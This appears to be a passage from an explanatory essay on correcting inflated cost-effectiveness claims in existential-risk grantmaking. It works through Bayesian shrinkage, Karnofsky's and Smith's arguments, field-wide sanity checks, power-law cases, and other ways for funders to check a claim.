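By its own estimate, the project is about 13 times as cost-effective as a typical one (26.7 ÷ 2). The base-10 logarithm of 13.35 is about 1.125, and the weight on the estimate is 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 0.2. Multiplying 1.125 by 0.2 gives 0.225, and 10<sup>0.225</sup> is about 1.7. After correction, the project is about 1.7 times as cost-effective as a typical one, or about $16 million per basis point.

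At that price, $2 million removes about an eighth of a basis point of risk. The project now costs more per basis point than the funding-to-risk ratio, but it is still more cost-effective than the reference project. A funder who supports everything more cost-effective than additional AI safety research should approve it, but one who accepts only projects below $5.4 million per basis point should not.

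The result depends heavily on the assumed error.

| Standard deviation of the error, in powers of ten | Typical size of the error | Weight on the claim | Corrected price per basis point | Beats $5.4 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | a factor of 1.8 | 0.8 | $3.4 million | Yes |
| 0.5 | a factor of 3.2 | 0.5 | $7.3 million | No |
| 1.0 | a factor of 10 | 0.2 | $15.9 million | No |
| 1.5 | a factor of 32 | 0.1 | $20.6 million | No |

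The project beats the reference project in every row, but only because the funder assumed that a typical project is as good as the reference project. Shrinkage never moves a claim past the typical value, so any claim below $26.7 million stays below it. If the typical proposal costs $80 million per basis point, the corrected price is about $38 million and the project fails this test too. The $80 million assumption may be more realistic, because a funder chooses a reference project partly for its quality.

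The $16 million is a median, like the $26.7 million. Using the expected number of basis points per dollar instead gives a price of about $9.4 million per basis point, which still misses the funding-to-risk ratio. This $9.4 million isn't comparable with the $7.4 million for AI safety research on the same measure, because the $7.4 million includes uncertainty about how much risk the whole field has removed, which the example leaves out.

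Unlike a flat discount, shrinkage can favour a modest estimate with good evidence. Suppose a second project is estimated at $8 million per basis point, with an error of only 0.25 powers of ten. Its corrected price is about $10 million, so it now ranks above the project estimated at $2 million. Shrinkage also lowers prices that are higher than typical. With the original inputs, an estimate of $200 million becomes about $40 million.

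The formula assumes that errors are equally likely in either direction. If applicants usually overstate their results by a factor of three, the funder should first raise the $2 million estimate to $6 million and then apply the formula, which gives about $20 million.

### Karnofsky's case against literal estimates

Karnofsky argued against ranking charities by their estimated value while ignoring how rough the estimates are. He accepted that funders should try to do as much good as possible on average, but doubted that they could work out how from an uncorrected calculation.

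One of his examples comes from a 2010 exchange with Giving What We Can, which recommended charities to donors. A published estimate put the cost of deworming at $3.40 for each year of healthy life. A member of the group reasoned that a deworming charity would still provide a year of healthy life for only about $4.60 if the 26% of its spending on advocacy and other work achieved nothing, and concluded that donors could support it without knowing what that 26% did. This calculation allows for waste by the charity but not for error in the $3.40 estimate, which could be much larger.

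Taking estimates literally can also lead to odd conclusions about ordinary choices. It implies that a person who can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit should let the child drown if they guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. It would also give charities little reason to be open about their work, since they could choose a programme with a high published estimate and hide any evidence that they were achieving less.

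Karnofsky's most extreme case is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands $10 and threatens to harm an enormous number of people if refused. However unlikely the threat, a large enough number seems to justify paying. Karnofsky supposes that the value of a person's actions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the stranger's claimed value, *X*, has an error with a standard deviation of *X*. The claim therefore gets a weight of 1/(1 + *X*<sup>2</sup>), which gives a corrected value of *X*/(1 + *X*<sup>2</sup>). A claim of 10 is corrected to about 0.1, and a claim of 100 to about 0.01.

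That result relies on the error growing in proportion to the claim. In the worked proposal, the error is a factor of ten however extravagant the claim, so a more extreme claim always gets a lower corrected price. An applicant could beat the $5.4 million ratio by claiming to remove a basis point for $9,000. Shrinkage alone is therefore a weak defence against an applicant willing to claim anything.

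Karnofsky didn't want funders to run every proposal through the formula, because he thought people learn a great deal from experience that they can't put into a formal prior (their belief before they see the estimate). He preferred to state his intuition openly and let others challenge it. He asked for more evidence for larger requests and relied most on conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis supported. He admitted that trusting one's gut can be an excuse for believing what one wants. A commenter added that charities may differ in value by many orders of magnitude, and that intuition often misses such differences. The commenter doubted that intuition alone could guide work on existential risk.

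### A prior that nobody can verify

The main reply to this correction is *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, published on Coverage Critic by Chris Smith, who once ran GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness analyses. He accepts that the correction may work very well for an organisation that has many past estimates and precise measurements of what those projects later achieved. Most charities have no such data, and for existential risk nobody has even one measured result to use in estimating how much true values vary.

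Smith calls the method a "wrong-way reduction", David Chapman's term for a simple solution that needs something people don't have. To judge how good one project is, the funder must say how good all such projects are and how wrong their estimates tend to be. Smith also objects to describing Karnofsky's intuitive judgement as a Bayesian correction. Anyone who can draw their prior can do the calculation, even if they can't justify the prior well. If they can't draw one, Smith thinks they are just reasoning carefully about something they don't understand well.

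Karnofsky had already conceded much of this. He asked whether a deworming charity should be compared with other deworming charities, health charities, or all charitable spending, and said he didn't know the average for any of these groups. When BeerAdvocate assumed fewer average-rated reviews for each beer, its rankings changed dramatically.

David Barry, a commenter on the GiveWell post, showed how much the assumed spread in charities' cost-effectiveness matters. He started from an estimate of $100 per life saved, which he had not yet corrected, and assumed that it belonged to a charity in the top 5%. The typical charity then saves a life for about $260 if the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10, and for about $4,500 if they differ by a factor of 10,000.

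Toby Ord agreed in another comment that people should move estimates towards a prior, but disputed the prior's shape. He argued that a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale fails at both ends even for health programmes, because some do harm and others save more money than they cost. The scale can't represent the cost-effectiveness of either kind. A project that might increase existential risk has the same problem.

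A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)* warned against averaging a prior and an estimate that hardly overlap. One of the post's charts combines a prior of 0, give or take 1, with an equally precise estimate of 10. In such a case, at least one of the two must be wrong, and averaging them to get 5 hides the problem. Another commenter answered that the charts were only meant to show how the formula works.

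A funder can test for this conflict. In the worked proposal, claims should have a standard deviation of √(0.25 + 1), or about 1.12 powers of ten. The $2 million claim is 1.125 powers of ten above the typical value, so about one claim in six should look at least as good. If the funder assumes an error of 0.25 instead of 1, only about one in 45 should. An applicant who claims a very precise estimate is therefore also implying that the project is very unusual.

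Funders can roughly estimate the variances from their own files. Suppose claims have a standard deviation of 1.12 powers of ten, and the difference between two equally skilled people's independent estimates of the same project has a standard deviation of 1.41. The variance of the error is then half of 1.41<sup>2</sup>, or about 1. The claims' total variance is about 1.25, which leaves 0.25 for true differences between projects. These are the variances in the worked proposal. But the method can't detect an error that both estimators share, such as the same mistaken figure for AI risk.

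### Adding up everyone's claims

A simpler check needs no prior. The funder calculates how much risk the whole field would remove if all its spending were as cost-effective as the project claims to be, then compares that with the total risk. The table assumes, for illustration, that a field spends $300 million a year.

| Price per basis point | Basis points removed in a year | Percentage points removed in a year |
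|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 3,000 | 30 |
| $2 million | 150 | 1.5 |
| $16 million | about 19 | about 0.19 |
| $26.7 million | about 11 | about 0.11 |

An average price of $100,000 per basis point is not credible. In one year, the field would remove almost twice as much risk as Ord estimates for the whole century. Even if catastrophe were otherwise certain, the field would eliminate the risk in three years and four months. This second calculation doesn't depend on an estimate of total risk, because no risk can exceed 10,000 basis points.

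An average of $2 million per basis point is harder to reject. At that price, $3 billion spent over ten years would have removed 15 percentage points of risk, most of Ord's 17. That should look suspicious to someone who accepts Ord's figure, but might not to someone who thinks the risk began at 50%. On Ord's figure, the average can't be lower than about $1.8 million, because the spending could remove at most 1,700 basis points.

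However, the check can't show which claim is wrong or that a plausible price is right. A field could pass at $26.7 million per basis point without having removed any risk. The check also doesn't rule out a price of $100,000 per basis point for a single project, since a small grant could achieve that while the rest of the field achieved far less.

### When a few projects really are exceptional

An estimate far above the average can be correct if a few people produce most of the effect. One version of the 2023 model of the AI safety workforce assumes that 350 people remove 10 percentage points of existential risk, or 100,000 microdooms, and that a tenth of them produce 90% of the effect. The average is about 286 microdooms per person. The most effective 35 people average about 2,570, nine times the overall average, and the other 315 average about 32.

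If everyone costs the same and the field pays $26.7 million per basis point of risk removed, the top tenth of people remove risk for about $3 million per basis point and the rest for about $240 million. A claim of $2 million from one applicant is therefore credible. But if all 350 people claimed to be as effective as the top tenth, their claims would add up to 90 percentage points of risk reduction, nine times the total assumed in the model.

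With such an uneven distribution, the earlier formula reduces extreme claims too much because it assumes that exceptional projects become rare very quickly as their value rises. Under a power law, which fits a 90–10 split, they become rare more slowly, and each tenfold increase in value reduces their frequency by the same proportion. The funder should then divide every claim well above the minimum by the same factor, which is about four for an error of 0.5 powers of ten. A project claimed to be 1,000 times as good as a typical one would then be estimated at about 250 times as good, compared with 32 times under the earlier formula.

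No data show which distribution fits existential-risk work. A funder assessing an exceptional claim will often do better to gather more evidence than to argue about the distribution. Averaging independent, equally noisy estimates divides the variance of the error by the number of estimates. If the average agrees with the applicant's claim, the corrected price in the worked proposal falls from $16 million with one estimate to about $11 million with two, $7.3 million with four and about $5.1 million with seven. The last figure is just below the funding-to-risk ratio.

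### Other ways to check a claim

Funders can also look for evidence that lets them rely less on the applicant's own estimate. The costs below are rough judgements, and the psychological evidence comes from tasks much simpler than preventing a catastrophe.

| Method | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Days or weeks of skilled work for each proposal | Mixed. Outsiders who predicted when students would finish an assignment were too pessimistic, and no more accurate |
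| Record of similar projects | Low if good records exist | Encouraging. Students' optimism disappeared when they worked out how past experience applied to the new task |
| Forecasts checked later | Little money, but years of waiting | Indirect. Thesis students predicted dates that were too early, but their predictions ranked one another fairly well |
| Applicants who rate rivals | A few hours for each applicant | Indirect. People overstate their own share of joint work, and this method excludes self-ratings |
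| Payment after results | Working capital for the project, then the cost of judging it | No direct measurement is possible for existential risk |

Outside evaluation makes the most sense for large grants. A $20,000 review adds 1% to the cost of a $2 million project but doubles the cost of a $20,000 one. Sempere suggests hiring forecasters or running a Delphi poll, in which people write down estimates with their reasons, read one another's reasons and revise their numbers. The first round has to be private, or people may just repeat the first estimate they hear.

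A record of similar projects helps correct estimates for the parts of a plan that other people have tried. If 40 similar groups tried to change a law and four succeeded, an applicant who claims a 60% chance of success has to explain the difference from 10%. The record is much less useful for estimating how far the law would reduce existential risk.

An organisation can forecast observable results, such as whether a law passes or how many trainees still work in the field after two years. Suppose it gives each of ten milestones a 70% chance and reaches four of them. The funder then has some reason to lower the organisation's next forecasts, although ten results are too few for a precise correction. Coverage Critic likewise advises funding some work that gives quick feedback, because the feedback shows how far a model can be trusted.

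Applicants know their field and can often spot weaknesses that a funder would miss. If each of 20 applicants rates five others, every proposal gets five ratings at little cost. But applicants compete for the same money, so they can gain by marking down strong rivals, and friends can agree to favour one another. Applicants may all overrate their field, too. The ratings are better suited to ranking proposals than to setting a price.

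Payment after results shifts the risk of failure to the applicant. Suppose a funder promises $5 million for each basis point of risk that a panel later credits a project with removing. A team that spends $2 million and expects to remove one basis point expects a profit of $3 million. If the team privately expects to remove only an eighth of a basis point, it expects to lose about $1.4 million and should not apply. The offer discourages deliberate exaggeration but attracts people who sincerely overestimate their work. It also favours groups with savings or investors. The panel can't observe basis points, so it will have to judge the project by its visible results or by another estimate.

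### Correcting a claim twice

A benchmark can also be a project's own estimate. Suppose the staff of a reference project estimate that it costs $4 million per basis point, and a new applicant claims $2 million. If the funder corrects only the applicant's figure, it rises to $16 million and the new project looks less cost-effective than the reference project. If both claims are equally noisy and the funder corrects both, the figures are $16 million for the new project and about $18 million for the reference project, so the new project looks more cost-effective.

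The opposite mistake is to correct for the same optimism twice. With the worked proposal's inputs, accepting uncorrected claims below about $6.3 million per basis point leads to the same decisions as requiring a corrected price below $20 million. If one staff member sets the bar at $6.3 million for this reason and another then corrects every claim before comparing it, an applicant would have to claim a price below $20,000 to pass. Almost every good project would fail, and any applicant who passed would probably be exaggerating. A funder should therefore record whether its bar applies to claims or to corrected prices. Zhang's bar, for example, already includes an allowance for optimism.

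Even with a consistent bar, a funder will sometimes approve a poor project or reject a good one. Zhang considered overspending on marginal projects more harmful than underspending, but didn't explain why. For a single grant, wrongly rejecting a project can do more harm than wrongly funding it. Suppose the $2 million project removes one basis point if its claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. Spent elsewhere at $5.4 million per basis point, the same money would remove 0.37. Wrongly funding the project then loses 0.27 basis points, while wrongly rejecting it loses 0.63, so the funder should approve the grant if the claim has more than a 30% chance of being true.

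Zhang's caution makes more sense if true claims are rare. If only ten of 100 such proposals make true claims, funding them all costs $200 million and removes 19 basis points, while the alternative would remove 37. Rejecting a project also has the advantage that a funder can reconsider it next year, but can't recover money it has spent. That advantage is smaller if much of the risk will arrive before next year's decision could reduce it.
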